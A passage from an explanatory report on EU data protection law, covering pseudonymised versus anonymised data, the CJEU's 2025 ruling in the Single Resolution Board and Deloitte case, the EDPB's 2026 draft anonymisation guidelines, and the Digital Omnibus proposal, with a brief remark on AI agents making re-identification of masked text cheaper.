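The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, draws the same distinction. According to its *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*, pseudonymisation makes it harder to link data to a person but does not aim to cut the link completely, while anonymisation makes the data impossible to link to anyone. The board adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation on January 16, 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). Later that year, a court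 clarified whether masked data are also personal for a recipient who doesn't have the table.

The case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte. It had replaced the names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to individuals, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision.

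The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the codes really prevent a recipient from identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them. It therefore had to tell the writers about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

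The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely follow the GDPR. By the same reasoning, Lindmark's masked letter remains personal data for the clinic, which must tell its patients who will receive their data. The letter might not be personal data for the model's operator, but only if the operator has no reasonable means of identifying Lindmark.

The EDPB was still working on its pseudonymisation guidelines in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). On July 7, 2026, it adopted separate draft guidelines on anonymisation that take the ruling into account. They were open for consultation until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft (EDPB, 2026), an organisation can either assess whether the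 data are anonymous for each recipient, given what that recipient can do, or use a simpler approach that may treat data as personal even when they are anonymous for some recipients.

The guidelines propose three criteria: no record isolation, no linkage and no inference. *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, explains that data meet the linkage criterion if nobody can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. They meet the inference criterion if nobody can draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. Data that fail a criterion need further analysis of whether someone could identify a person in practice. Replacing a name with the same label in several datasets would make the linkage criterion hard to meet.

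Better models could also change a text's legal status even if the text stays the same. Because the GDPR's test considers cost and technology, data that once took an investigator days to trace may become identifiable when an agent can trace it for a few dollars. The experiments by Lermen and colleagues make it harder to argue that nobody would try to identify the people in a masked text, though they don't settle the status of any particular text.

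The legal definition has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but a February 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the revision, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The Council announced an agreed negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.
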